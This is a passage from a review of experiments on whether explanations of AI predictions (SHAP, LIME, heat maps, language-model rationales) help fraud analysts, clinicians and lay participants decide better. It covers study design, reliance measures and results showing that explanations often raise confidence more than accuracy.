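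The second study brought the experiment closer to the analysts' normal work. Amarasinghe and colleagues restored the true fraud rate among reviewed purchases, 15%. They let the analysts escalate a suspicious purchase to a senior colleague, as they can in the live system, and raised the number of purchases to 500 in each condition. They also added two kinds of sham explanation, one listing randomly chosen features and the other listing irrelevant facts such as the last two digits of the customer's IP address.

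Their other main change was to measure the money lost through wrong decisions. Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, but some cost the retailer more than others. Amarasinghe and colleagues assumed that a legitimate customer would eventually bring in another three times the value of the current order, so approving a legitimate $100 order is worth $400. Declining it costs $80 on average: $50 because there is a 50% chance that the customer won't pay another way, and $30 because there is a 10% chance of losing the $300 of future business. Approving a fraudulent $100 order costs $300, to cover the lost goods, the fees and the risk of attracting more fraud. The final measure is the revenue lost as a percentage of what perfect decisions would have earned.

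The table gives accuracy in both studies. The other columns are from the second study.

| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, first study | Accuracy, second study | Revenue lost | Mean time | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79 s | 5.9% |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51 s | 2.2% |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67 s | 3.2% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 80.9% | 10.0% | 66 s | 2.8% |
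| With LIME | 58.6% | 83.2% | 11.6% | 58 s | 2.6% |
| With random features | – | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56 s | 1.2% |
| With irrelevant features | – | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62 s | 1.6% |

None of the three explanation methods significantly changed accuracy, revenue lost or escalations compared with the score alone. SHAP and TreeInterpreter slowed the analysts by about 16 and 14 seconds. Some of that is because Amarasinghe and colleagues added ten minutes to the decision time for every escalation. SHAP's extra escalations, which could be due to chance, account for about 6 of its 16 seconds.

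The analysts made much the same decisions with sham explanations as with real ones. They could tell the two apart, since they rated the sham information as far worse and felt less confident with it, but this had no measurable effect on how well they caught fraud.

Real explanations made the analysts more confident. They said they were sure of their decision 24% of the time with the score alone, 27% with SHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME. A survey of the analysts' confidence would therefore have favoured LIME, which also had the highest revenue loss, although that difference could be due to chance.

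The fraud rate probably explains much of the difference between the studies. In the first, the analysts approved 77% of purchases when only half were legitimate, presumably because they expected fraud to be as rare as it is in their normal work. The 15% rate also makes accuracy a poor measure. An analyst who approved every purchase would be right 85% of the time, higher than any accuracy in the table, but would also lose more revenue than any condition in the table, about 13% if fraudulent and legitimate orders were of similar value.

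Amarasinghe and colleagues changed several things at once, so nobody can say how much each change mattered. Both studies also showed the conditions in a fixed order, so the effect of the explanations can't be separated from the effect of practice. The second study had only about 75 fraudulent purchases in each condition, so it could have missed a modest benefit or harm. Still, its results give no reason to think these explanations helped.

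Both fraud studies are task-grounded, so using real experts on real cases is not enough to make a result carry over. The same problem could arise in a reader study. If half the scans show a tumour, but radiologists normally find one in a small fraction of patients, they may respond to an explanation differently than they would at work.

### The case for simplified tests

Simplified tests take less time and money than realistic ones. Buçinca and colleagues concede that realistic experiments require so much of both that making them mandatory could slow the field down. Their own simplified prediction task took about seven minutes and paid each worker $2. The fraud studies had only three analysts available and used all of them. A hospital would struggle to have its radiologists compare twenty kinds of heat map.

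Simplified tests can also isolate a single factor. In *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024) asked online participants to assess the health of imaginary aliens, so that nobody could draw on medical knowledge. They presented the explanations as advice from an "alien researcher" and never mentioned AI, so that participants' attitudes to AI would not affect the results. Doctors bring their knowledge and attitudes to a test, which makes it harder to tell why one explanation worked better than another.

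A third use of simplified tasks is to screen out confusing explanation methods. An explanation that people misread when they have nothing else to do is unlikely to help a busy doctor. But screening is a weak basis for choosing among methods that people understand. In the food experiments, screening by prediction accuracy would have rated the two forms of explanation as equal, although people were much worse at catching errors with one than with the other.

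### Choosing a better simplified task

Liao, Zhang and colleagues, in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, argue that researchers should design simplified tasks around what matters most in the intended use. A doctor using a risk score needs to know when not to rely on it. Forward simulation doesn't test this, because it rewards people for predicting the model's output even when that output is wrong. Liao and colleagues suggest asking people to judge from the explanation whether the model is uncertain, but they offer this as speculation and don't test it.

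Nofshin and colleagues studied which properties of an explanation matter for which task. They compared explanations that were as faithful as possible with others that were sparse (using few features), robust (changing little between similar cases), or both. Because testing every combination on people would be expensive, they first ran the experiments on simulated users. Each simulated user was a very small decision tree, trained on ten examples of a task and then tested on new questions. To mimic human limits, the tree could check at most two conditions per case and received only rounded numbers. Another version simulated time pressure by using only the two most important features.

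The simulations predicted that the best explanation would depend on the task:

- To detect whether a model had used a forbidden feature, faithful explanations would work best, since even a small influence counts.
- To say how the output would change if an input changed, robust explanations would work best, because they describe the general trend.
- To predict the output, faithful and sparse explanations would work equally well, but sparse ones would be better under time pressure.

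The researchers then gave people the same tasks, presented as the alien scenarios. Of the 17 differences between explanations that the simulations had predicted, 7 appeared among the 156 participants who passed the comprehension checks. When the researchers counted only the better-scoring half of each group, 13 appeared. The second figure is weaker evidence, because selecting people by their scores after the test favours those who had found a way to do the task. Each group also had only about ten people. But no predicted difference was significantly reversed, so simulation may be useful for deciding what to test first.

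No single simplified task can identify the best explanation of a clinical AI model for every purpose. Suppose a hospital wants to check whether a model uses patients' insurance status. A test in which people predict how changing an input would affect the model's output might favour a robust explanation, which could hide the small influence the hospital is looking for.

The experiment also gives reason to doubt that simplified tasks force people to attend to explanations. Some participants who were given robust explanations did well by ignoring them and working out rules from the training examples. Their scores made the explanations look helpful, though they may only have been easy to ignore.

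This research links simulated users to lay people doing artificial tasks. It doesn't show that the same explanations would help professionals at work. It also had no group without explanations, so it cannot measure the effect of adding them.

### Do simplified decisions carry over better?

Researchers can also keep the decision but have lay people make it instead of professionals. Participants give their own answer with the AI's help, as a doctor would. Researchers can then see whether an explanation improves decisions and whether it makes people follow wrong advice, neither of which a prediction task measures.

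Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 27 master's students visual puzzles in which they had to choose the missing panel in a pattern of shapes. For each puzzle, the students answered alone, saw the AI's answer and could change their own, then saw an explanation and could change their answer again. The explanation was either a written rationale or a heat map. Accuracy rose from 37% to 50% when the students saw the AI's answer, and was 49% after the explanation. Their confidence, on a five-point scale, barely changed when they saw the AI's answer (3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 after the explanation.

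A second experiment assigned 100 students to work alone or with one of four kinds of AI support. Students working alone got 25% of the puzzles right, compared with between 54% and 61% for those with AI support. Students given either kind of explanation did not do significantly better than those given only the AI's answer.

In this experiment, Cohen and colleagues chose puzzles so that the AI was right on exactly 60% of them, and that choice could affect which support looks best. Students who saw a written rationale were correct on 84% of the puzzles that the AI got right and 16% of those it got wrong. For students who saw the AI's probability for each possible answer, the figures were 76% and 38%. These differences were not statistically significant, but if they were real, students with probabilities would score higher when the AI is right 60% of the time, by 61% to 57%. If the AI were right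 90% of the time, students with rationales would score higher, by 77% to 72%, provided they responded to its right and wrong answers as before. A simplified test with an unrealistically poor model could therefore lead a hospital with a good one to choose the wrong display.

The results were different when the task was verbal. Cohen and colleagues gave 80 students logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, again with an AI that was right 60% of the time. Students got 49% right when they saw only the AI's answer, 56% when they also saw a rationale written by human experts, and 73% when the rationale was written by a language model. When the AI was wrong, students still found the correct answer 48% of the time with the language model's rationale, compared with 28% without it.

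When a question is a verbal argument, the rationale and the question are both in words, so readers can check one against the other. Checking a written description of a pattern of shapes takes more work. This may be why explanations helped with one task and not the other, but the two experiments also used different AI models and different questions.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested written explanations on everyday predictions. Its 320 online participants judged whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a language model's prediction, and some also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations did not significantly change participants' accuracy, but they made participants follow the model more often,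 whether it was right or wrong.

This experiment also tests the idea that explanations fail because people don't read them. The text appeared word by word, and participants couldn't answer until all of it had appeared. That should have encouraged them to read it, and their greater reliance on the model suggests that many did. Accuracy still didn't improve, so lack of attention can't be the only reason explanations fail.

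Simplified decision tasks are probably a better guide than prediction tasks, because they can reveal over-reliance. Their results on visual puzzles, incomes and grades also resemble those for the fraud analysts, who became more confident without making better decisions. But explanations improved accuracy in the food and LSAT experiments, so the result depends heavily on which simplified decision the researchers choose. None of these experiments gave the same explanations to both lay people and professionals, which would be the most direct test.

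The experiments also come from different periods and used different models. The food experiments used a simulated AI, and the fraud studies used a model built from decision trees on purchases from 2019. Cohen and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and an image network for the puzzles, and ChatGPT-5 for the LSAT questions. Marusich and colleagues used GPT-4o in March 2025. Newer language models may write more accurate or more persuasive explanations, and the experiments with lay people don't show which change would matter more to a clinician.

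## How can a study measure what an explanation adds?

To measure what an explanation adds, a study has to compare clinicians who see a prediction and an explanation with clinicians who see the same prediction alone. If the study assigns clinicians to these groups at random, the difference between the groups' average results estimates the explanation's incremental effect. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, call this difference the behavioural value of the explanation and note that it can be negative. Many studies make a different comparison, and readers can easily mistake the result for evidence about explanations.

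### The arms of a study

For the woman with a 32% risk of sepsis, a full study would compare four conditions, called arms.

| Arm | What the clinician sees besides the patient's data |
|---|---|
| No AI | Nothing |
| Prediction alone | The 32% risk |
| Prediction and placebo explanation | The 32% risk and a list of contributions that do not come from the model |
| Prediction and real explanation | The 32% risk and the model's actual contributions |

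A study needs the no-AI arm to find out whether the prediction helps. Without it, an explanation can look useful when it only partly offsets the harm from the prediction, as may have happened in the first fraud study.

A placebo explanation, such as the sham ones in the second fraud study, looks like a real one but contains no information about how the model reached its prediction. Placebos are useful because an explanation can affect people just by being there, for instance by making them pause or making the system look competent. Guo and colleagues re-analysed an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Highlighting the words that mattered most to the model raised accuracy by 10 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7 to 13), while highlighting random words raised it by 7 points (3 to 10). Much of the benefit may therefore have depended little on which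 words were highlighted.

A study that tests a placebo explanation still needs a group that sees only the prediction, because a misleading placebo may lower clinicians' scores. Suppose clinicians score 79% with the prediction alone, 74% when a misleading placebo is added and 79% when the real explanation is added instead. The real explanation beats the placebo by 5 points, but clinicians do no better with it than with the prediction alone.

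Researchers can also vary two features of a display at once. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 online participants to judge used-car prices with advice from an AI that combined photographs with technical specifications. Everyone saw the combined advice. The researchers independently varied whether participants also saw the AI's conclusion from each source and whether they saw a written explanation. This design let them test each feature on all 240 people and check whether the explanation's effect depended on the other feature, which it did not.

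### Five anaesthetists and a missing arm

The study of anaesthetists that Amarasinghe and colleagues criticised illustrates what a study loses without a prediction-only arm. *Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery* (Lundberg, Nair and colleagues, 2017) describes Prescience, a model built from the records of about 53,000 operations. Prescience estimates the risk that a patient's blood oxygen will fall too low, either at some point in the operation or within the next five minutes.

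The explanations were SHAP contributions, which the display converted into multipliers. In the paper's example, the odds of low oxygen are 2.4 times normal. A high body mass index multiplies the odds by 1.9, shallow breaths by 1.4, a normal pulse by 0.75 and all other factors together by 1.2.

Five practising anaesthetists viewed replays of recorded operations and estimated the risk that oxygen would fall, 198 times at the start of an operation and 523 times during one. They had Prescience's prediction and explanation for about half of these estimates, and only the patient's data for the rest. The table gives the area under the curve, which is the probability that a case in which oxygen later fell received a higher risk estimate than one in which it did not; guessing would score 0.5.

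| | Start of operation | Next five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Anaesthetists with patient data only | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Anaesthetists with prediction and explanation | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Model alone | 0.83 | 0.81 |

Lundberg and colleagues conclude that Prescience improved the anaesthetists' predictions, which is true of the display as a whole. But an anaesthetist who ignored the explanation and copied the model's number would have scored 0.83 at the start of an operation, so the number alone could account for the entire gain. If anaesthetists shown only the number would have scored 0.70, the explanation added 0.06. If they would have scored 0.80, the explanation lowered their score by 0.04, perhaps by giving them reasons to reject a good estimate. The researchers found that when the anaesthetists departed from the model's estimate, they were more likely to be wrong than right.

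The paper also argues that an explanation can direct an anaesthetist to something they can change, such as the volume of the patient's breaths. This argument is sensible, but the experiment couldn't have detected such a benefit even with the missing arm, because the participants only estimated risks and didn't treat patients.

From these results, Lundberg and colleagues calculate that anaesthetists who now anticipate 15% of episodes of low oxygen could anticipate 30% with Prescience, or about 2.4 million more episodes a year in the United States. That estimate depends on how closely the recorded cases resemble ordinary practice. The researchers selected cases so that oxygen fell in about half of the operations and in a third of the five-minute windows. They also kept only clear-cut moments, in which oxygen either dropped from at least 95% to 92% or less, or stayed at 95% or above. They acknowledge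 that Prescience still needs a trial during live operations.

SHAP has become the most common explanation method for prediction models in anaesthesia, according to a review by Wang, Song and Wang (2026), *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*. The review also found that hospitals have adopted few of these models and that the field has no standard way to evaluate explanations.

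Recent studies still leave out the group needed to measure what an explanation adds, one that sees the AI's answer alone. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors answered dermatology questions unaided, then saw a language model's answer together with the sources it cited. No group saw the answer without the sources, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the sources from that of the answer.

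### Who sees which version, and when

In a within-clinician design, each clinician works with every version of the display. This is efficient because an unusually skilled or careless clinician affects all the versions equally. But people change as they work. Suppose clinicians gain 2 points from practice between one block of cases and the next, and everyone sees the prediction alone before the explanation. The explanation will then appear to add 2 points even if it does nothing. Both fraud studies had this weakness. If half of the clinicians see the explanation first, practice favours each version equally and its effect cancels out.

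Reversing the order does not remove every kind of learning. A doctor who has read fifty explanations may notice that the model gives lactate too much weight, and will remember this when the explanations are removed. Her performance with the prediction alone then includes some of the explanations' benefit, and the measured difference is too small. Lundberg and colleagues mixed aided and unaided tasks in random order, so their anaesthetists could have carried knowledge from one to the other. They did keep memory of specific cases from affecting the results, by dividing the cases into two sets. Three anaesthetists had help with only the first set and two with only the second, so nobody judged the same case twice.

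In a between-clinician design, each person sees only one version, so seeing one can't affect how they respond to the other. Such a study needs many more people, however, because the groups will differ somewhat by chance. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, used this design with 200 online participants, who judged whether hotel reviews were fake. One group saw the AI's verdict, and the other saw the verdict with the words that influenced it highlighted.

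Researchers also choose whether clinicians answer before they see the prediction. In a sequential study, clinicians commit to an answer, see the advice and may then revise. In a concurrent study, they see the case and the advice together. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance, of which 20 used a sequential design and 4 a concurrent one, with some using both. Sequential designs are popular because they record what the person thought before the AI could influence them.

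In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) give two reasons for caution about sequential experiments. People may stick to an answer because they have already given it, and in many real settings nobody makes an independent judgment first. A nurse who learns of possible sepsis from an alert has no earlier answer to defend, so a sequential experiment will probably underestimate how far that nurse would follow the model.

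In some sequential studies, participants see the prediction first and the explanation later on the same case. They therefore get extra time and a chance to reconsider along with the explanation, and either might improve their answers. The simplest remedy is to give participants in the prediction-only arm the same extra time and chance to reconsider.

### Counting clinicians and cases

Twenty clinicians who each read 50 cases give 1,000 answers, but these contain less information than answers from 1,000 different clinicians, because one person's answers tend to resemble each other. A standard formula gives the effective number of answers:

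effective number = total answers / (1 + (answers per clinician − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ is the share of the variation in answers that comes from differences between clinicians. If ρ is only 0.05, the 1,000 answers carry about as much information as 290 independent ones. This calculation applies when each clinician sees only one version. When each clinician sees both, stable differences in skill cancel, and the uncertainty depends more on how much the explanation's effect varies between clinicians.

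Cases cause the same problem. If every radiologist reads the same 20 scans and the heat map is excellent on three of them, the benefit will appear in every radiologist's score. Recruiting more radiologists won't show that the benefit depends on those three scans. The analysis should therefore account for variation among both clinicians and cases, for example by repeatedly drawing random samples of each and recalculating the result.

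Lundberg and colleagues resampled only the time points, not the five anaesthetists. Their p-values, below 0.0001 for the improvement on both tasks, therefore support the claim that these five would do better on new cases, but are not good evidence about anaesthetists in general. Chanda and colleagues resampled doctors but not questions. Leaving out the questions matters less because they spread 736 answers over 320 questions.

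### Measures of reliance

When the answer is a number, such as a dose or a probability, researchers can measure how far the advice moves it:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

If a doctor plans to give 20 mg of a drug, sees advice to give 30 mg and settles on 26 mg, the doctor has moved 6 of the 10 mg toward the advice, so the weight of advice is 0.6. Ignoring the advice gives 0 and adopting it fully gives 1. The measure is undefined when the doctor's initial dose equals the model's, and it is unstable when the two are close. Going from 29 mg to 31 mg on advice of 30 mg gives a weight of 2, although the dose changed by only 2 mg.

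Weight of advice does not measure whether the change was an improvement. The doctor's error shrank from 10 mg to 4 mg if the best dose was 30 mg, but doubled from 2 mg to 4 mg if it was 22 mg. In the earlier sepsis example, the doctor moved from 15% to 25% after seeing the model's 32%, a weight of about 0.59. She returned to 15% after seeing the explanation, which reduced the weight to 0. Returning to 15% was the better response because she knew about the seizure.

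For yes-or-no answers, Schemmer and colleagues propose two ratios that take correctness into account. Both use only cases where the person's first answer differs from the model's.

relative AI reliance = cases where the person switched to the model's correct answer / cases where the person was wrong at first and the model was right

relative self-reliance = cases where the person kept a correct answer / cases where the person was right at first and the model was wrong

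Someone who always knew whether to trust the AI or their own judgment would score 100% on both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Someone who always followed the AI would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and someone who always kept their own answer would score the reverse.

An older approach counts every final answer that matches wrong advice as over-reliance, and Raees and Papangelis found it in 10 of their 22 studies. This approach attributes a doctor's mistake to the advice even if she would have made the same mistake alone. Schemmer and colleagues exclude such cases because it is unclear whether the advice had any influence.

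In Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment, relative AI reliance was 30% when people saw only the AI's verdict and 39% when they also saw highlighted words (p = 0.05). Relative self-reliance was 72% and 69%, which was not a significant difference. They infer that the explanations did not simply make people follow the AI more often, since that would have significantly lowered self-reliance. That inference is too strong because, judging from the reported test statistic, the data are compatible with anything from a 10-point fall in self-reliance to a 5-point rise.

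Participants' trust in the AI hardly differed between the groups, averaging 4.45 out of 7 without explanations and 4.40 with them. A study that relied on the questionnaire alone would have missed the change in behaviour.

In practice, the ratios use only a fraction of the data. Chanda and colleagues collected 736 decisions, but the doctor was initially wrong and the model right in only 171 of them, and the doctor was initially right and the model wrong in only 48. In these cases, the doctors adopted correct advice 64.3% of the time and resisted wrong advice 64.6% of the time. The second figure has a confidence interval of 51% to 78%, so even this study can't measure resistance to wrong advice precisely. A good model makes the problem worse because it gives doctors fewer errors to resist.

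### The same score from different behaviour

An invented example shows why accuracy alone isn't enough to measure what an explanation adds. Working alone on the same 100 cases, a clinician would get 70 right and a model would get 80 right. The clinician sees the model's answers, with or without explanations. For simplicity, she never changes an answer that the model agrees with.

| Who is right at first | Cases | Finally right, prediction alone | Finally right, with explanation |
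|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician and model | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Only the model | 20 | 12 | 16 |
| Only the clinician | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Neither | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **100** | **79** | **79** |

Accuracy is the same with and without the explanation because the errors it helps the clinician correct are offset by new ones. With the explanation, she sides with the model in 23 of their 30 disagreements, up from 15. Relative AI reliance rises from 60% to 80%, so she corrects four more of her own errors. Relative self-reliance falls from 70% to 30%, so she makes four new errors that she would otherwise have avoided.

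Whether that exchange is acceptable depends on the cases. If the four corrected errors were unnecessary biopsies and the four new ones are missed cancers, patients are worse off even though the score is the same. Schemmer and colleagues add that an error someone makes because they followed the AI's advice differs ethically from one they would have made anyway.

Both totals are also below 80, the score for always following the model. A clinician who always picked the right side in a disagreement would score 90. Schemmer and colleagues say that people rely on an AI appropriately only if the person and the AI together outperform either one alone. That is a useful standard for deciding whether to keep a clinician in charge, but it doesn't measure the explanation's incremental effect. An explanation that raised this clinician's score from 74 to 79 would add 5 points without meeting the standard.

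Real explanations can produce a similar tradeoff. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations containing examples adopted correct advice more often than people who saw only feature-based ones. But the people who saw examples resisted wrong advice less often than people who saw no explanation.

A concurrent study has no first answers, so it can't calculate the two ratios, but it can still detect the change. Schoeffer and colleagues show that in a yes-or-no task, three percentages are enough to work out how often people followed correct advice:

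followed correct advice = (final accuracy + share of advice followed + model's accuracy − 100) / 2

In the invented example, the clinician's final answer matches the model's in 85 cases with the prediction alone and 93 with the explanation. The formula gives (79 + 85 + 80 − 100) / 2 = 72 cases of following correct advice with the prediction alone and 76 with the explanation. She therefore agrees with wrong advice in 13 cases with the prediction alone and 17 with the explanation.

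Higher accuracy can be misleading too. Schoeffer and colleagues consider people who can't tell good advice from bad and so follow both equally often. If the model is right 70% of the time and they follow half of its advice, they will be right 50% of the time on average. If an explanation leads them to follow 90%, they will be right 66% of the time, although they are no better at spotting errors. In Mishra and colleagues' used-car study, explanations similarly improved accuracy by making people follow the advice more, and the advice was right 75% of the time.

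### How often the advice is wrong

Researchers often show participants far more wrong advice than they would meet in practice. Schemmer and colleagues used an AI that was 86% accurate, but they selected 16 reviews per person so that it was right on exactly half. A random sample would have given each person only about two errors, too few to measure how well anyone resists wrong advice.

A study can use such a selection and still estimate the effect at a realistic error rate, provided it reports the two ratios separately. In the 100-case example, the explanation raised relative AI reliance by 20 points and lowered relative self-reliance by 40. The change in the number of correct answers is therefore

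0.2 × cases where only the model is right − 0.4 × cases where only the clinician is right

With 20 and 10 such cases, the result is zero. In a hospital with 25 and 5, the same explanation would add 3 correct answers per 100 cases. In a hospital with 15 and 15, it would reduce the number of correct answers by 3 per 100 cases.

This calculation assumes that people respond to right and wrong advice in the same way whatever the error rate, which is doubtful. Schoeffer and colleagues cite evidence that people rely too much on very accurate systems and too little on less accurate ones. A clinician who sees the model make a mistake every few minutes will become wary, while one who sees a mistake once a month may stop checking. It is probably best to use extra errors to measure resistance to wrong advice, then confirm the result in a second group that sees errors at the natural rate.

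The participants also need to resemble the people who would use the AI. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were novices or crowd workers. They may know too little to challenge wrong advice, so their relative self-reliance is a poor guide to a specialist's.

### The most an explanation could add

Guo and colleagues ask how much an explanation could help someone who reasons perfectly. They describe a decision by its possible actions, the unknown state of the world and a payoff for each combination. In their medical example, a doctor decides whether to do a biopsy. The payoff is 1 for a biopsy that finds disease, 0 for an unnecessary biopsy and 0.5 for no biopsy. A perfect reasoner calculates the probability of disease from everything she has seen and takes the action with the higher expected payoff, so she does a biopsy if the probability is above 50%.

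Suppose the X-ray and the patient's records put the probability at 70%. A computer then produces a heat map from the same X-ray and the model's prediction. The ideal reasoner could have produced that map herself, so seeing it leaves the probability at 70% and the decision unchanged. In symbols, let R be the best average payoff that anyone could achieve with given information. Then

R(inputs, prediction, explanation) = R(inputs, prediction)

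Guo and colleagues prove this with a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell, which implies that processing a signal cannot add information to it. By the same reasoning, an ideally rational doctor who has all the model's inputs gains nothing from the prediction either.

The theorem also limits how much any explanation could add. For someone who otherwise knows only how common the disease is, the limit is R(inputs) minus the best payoff without seeing the inputs. It depends on the decision and the data, and is the same for every explanation method. For chest X-rays and a payoff like the one above, Guo and colleagues estimate it at about 0.12, or a quarter of the payoff without the inputs. Four kinds of explanation, including LIME and SHAP, contained only a small part of that information by themselves, so any large benefit would have to come from helping doctors use the X-ray better.

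In the 100-case example, the corresponding ceiling could be below or above 90. A score of 90 requires knowing who is right whenever the clinician and the model disagree, and the patient's data may not show that. But an ideal reasoner might solve some of the ten cases that both got wrong.

The proof is sound, but its assumptions rarely hold in a hospital. One assumption is that the clinician sees all the inputs, but Prescience uses 3,905 features during an operation, more than anyone could take in. If a nurse has not opened the latest laboratory results, an explanation that lists a high lactate gives her new information. But a plain list of the same values might help just as much. A study could test this by adding an arm that shows the prediction and those values, without their contributions to the prediction.

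A second assumption is that the explanation contains only information from the inputs and the prediction. This holds for a heat map but not for the citations in the study by Chanda and colleagues, which came from guidelines, textbooks and case reports that the doctor might never have read.

The ideal reasoner also knows how often disease is present for each combination of inputs, prediction and explanation. No clinician knows this about a new model. If an explanation shows that the model treats a harmless old scar as a tumour, the doctor learns that the prediction is unreliable for this patient. Even a perfectly logical doctor with limited experience could learn from an explanation, both about the model and about patterns it found in thousands of patients. Guo and colleagues' claim that offering explanations assumes people are irrational therefore seems too strong.

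Finally, the ideal reasoner thinks instantly and without effort. Guo and colleagues accept that an explanation can help real people by making information easier to extract, or by helping them judge whether a prediction is correct. An explanation can only do this if people have some knowledge to check it against. Someone who knew nothing about X-rays or the model would have no reason to find one heat map more convincing than another. If an explanation saves time without changing decisions, a study that measures only accuracy won't measure that benefit.

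The ceiling is most useful before an experiment begins, when researchers can ask clinicians to judge cases without explanations and estimate how much useful information the clinicians leave unused. With images such as X-rays, every case is different, so a naive calculation would assume that the ideal reasoner has perfect knowledge of each one. Guo and colleagues avoid this by grouping similar cases, but their estimate then depends on how the cases are grouped.

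They applied the method to an older experiment in which people judged whether product reviews were positive or negative. The explanations contained almost no useful information that people were not already using, and their measured effects on accuracy ranged from a loss of 2 percentage points to a gain of 1. In the hotel-review experiment, people judged poorly on their own, so an explanation could help far more.

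## Do explanations make diagnosis more accurate?

AI predictions often make clinicians more accurate at reading medical images, but adding explanations to those predictions usually changes their accuracy very little. The clearest gain from an explanation so far is 2.8 percentage points, in a study of dermatologists who always saw the explanations last. Many studies that appear to show larger gains compare clinicians who have AI help with clinicians who have none.

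### Estimating a fetus's age

In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar to estimate the age of a fetus from an ultrasound image of its head. Sonographers normally measure the head and consult a growth chart, but here they had to judge by eye, which they aren't trained to do. Participants went through the same 65 images three times, with at least a day between sessions. They worked alone the first time, with the model's estimate the second time, and with both the estimate and an explanation the third time.

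The model adapts Chen and colleagues' prototype network. It estimates a fetus's age as a range of about two weeks, such as 18 to 20 weeks. The explanation shows parts of training images that resemble parts of the new image, with the age of the fetus in each training image. The full network uses 65 prototypes, which is too many to show, so the researchers pruned it until four matches covered an average of 80% of the model's reasoning.

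The clinicians' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 when they saw the model's estimate (p = 0.008). Adding the explanation reduced it to 14.3 days, but this further drop was not statistically significant (p = 0.6). The model's own average error was 9.4 days, so most clinicians would have done better by using its estimates unchanged.

Clinicians responded very differently to the explanations. Six made more accurate estimates, by up to 7.1 days, and four made less accurate ones, by up to 4.6 days. For five of the clinicians, the paper also reports how often their estimates fell within the model's range.

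| Clinician | Agreed with the model, estimate alone | Agreed with the model, with explanation | Change in average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 98% | −7.1 days |
| B | 29% | 37% | −7.1 days |
| C | 100% | 100% | −1.1 days |
| D | 100% | 100% | +0.4 days |
| E | 97% | 69% | +4.4 days |

Clinician A wrote that seeing which area the model used had improved their trust and understanding. Clinician E wrote that the explanations made them lose interest in the model's opinion, so they stopped revealing its predictions. The model was much more accurate than the clinicians, so a clinician's error would usually fall the more they followed it. The explanations probably changed how much A and E followed the model in general, not how well they judged each image. That doesn't explain why clinician B improved as much as A while still disagreeing with the model on most images.

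Nothing the researchers recorded beforehand, including age and experience, predicted who would benefit from explanations. Clinicians who said afterwards that the explanations were helpful tended to have improved more (a correlation of 0.74). This suggests that they had some sense of whether the explanations were helping them, but a hospital couldn't use judgments made afterwards to decide in advance who should see explanations.

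Ten people are too few to settle whether the explanations helped on average. The researchers' test also treated the sessions as if each had different participants. A paired calculation from the ten published changes gives an average improvement of 1.4 days, with a 95% confidence interval from a 4.5-day improvement to a 1.7-day deterioration. The explanations could therefore have improved accuracy by more than half as much as the model's estimate did, or slightly reduced it.

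The fixed order is another problem, because everyone saw the explanations in the third session, on images they had already judged twice. Practice alone could explain an improvement of 1.4 days, but boredom could have hidden a larger one. Confidence also rose slightly in the third session, from 3.33 to 3.39 on a five-point scale, though the researchers acknowledge that some participants may have felt more confident because they had become familiar with the task.

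### A heat map of a brain tumour

In *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, Jin, Fatehi and colleagues tested heat maps with 35 neurosurgeons in Canada, 21 of them residents. Each participant read up to 25 MRI scans and decided whether the tumour was a glioblastoma, the most aggressive grade of glioma, or a lower-grade glioma. For each scan, they first answered on their own, then could revise their answer after seeing the model's, and again after seeing a heat map. The model was right on 22 of the 25 scans.

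Average accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with the AI prediction (p = 0.002), and 88.5% with both the prediction and the heat map (p = 0.35 compared with the prediction alone). The 0.8-point difference with the heat map is about one more correct answer in 120 scans.

The heat maps had little effect on the neurosurgeons' answers. Seeing the model's prediction led them to change 44 of 759 answers, 36 for the better. Seeing the heat map led them to change 13, 9 for the better and 4 for the worse. In 47 cases they shared the model's mistake after seeing its prediction, and the heat map led them to the correct answer in only 3 of these.

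The result is unlikely to be due to an unfaithful explanation method, because the researchers had compared 16 methods and chosen the one that most accurately reflected what the model computed. They attribute the result to the fact that a heat map marks a region without describing any clinical feature or giving a reason. A neurosurgeon can usually see where the tumour is, and a coloured patch doesn't help with the harder task of deciding what its appearance means.

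As in other sequential studies, participants got an extra chance to reconsider when they saw the heat map, but they may have been reluctant to change an answer they had already given twice. The researchers based the sample size on a pilot that compared unaided doctors with doctors who saw the prediction and found a large effect. They did not plan the study to detect a gain of one or two points from the heat map.

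Participants' interest in the heat maps also varied. The researchers asked them before each heat map whether they wanted to see it, and 23 of the 35 said yes for fewer than three scans in ten. Participants were more likely to want one when they disagreed with the model. A hospital could reasonably offer heat maps on request, but this experiment gives no reason to expect them to make diagnosis more accurate.

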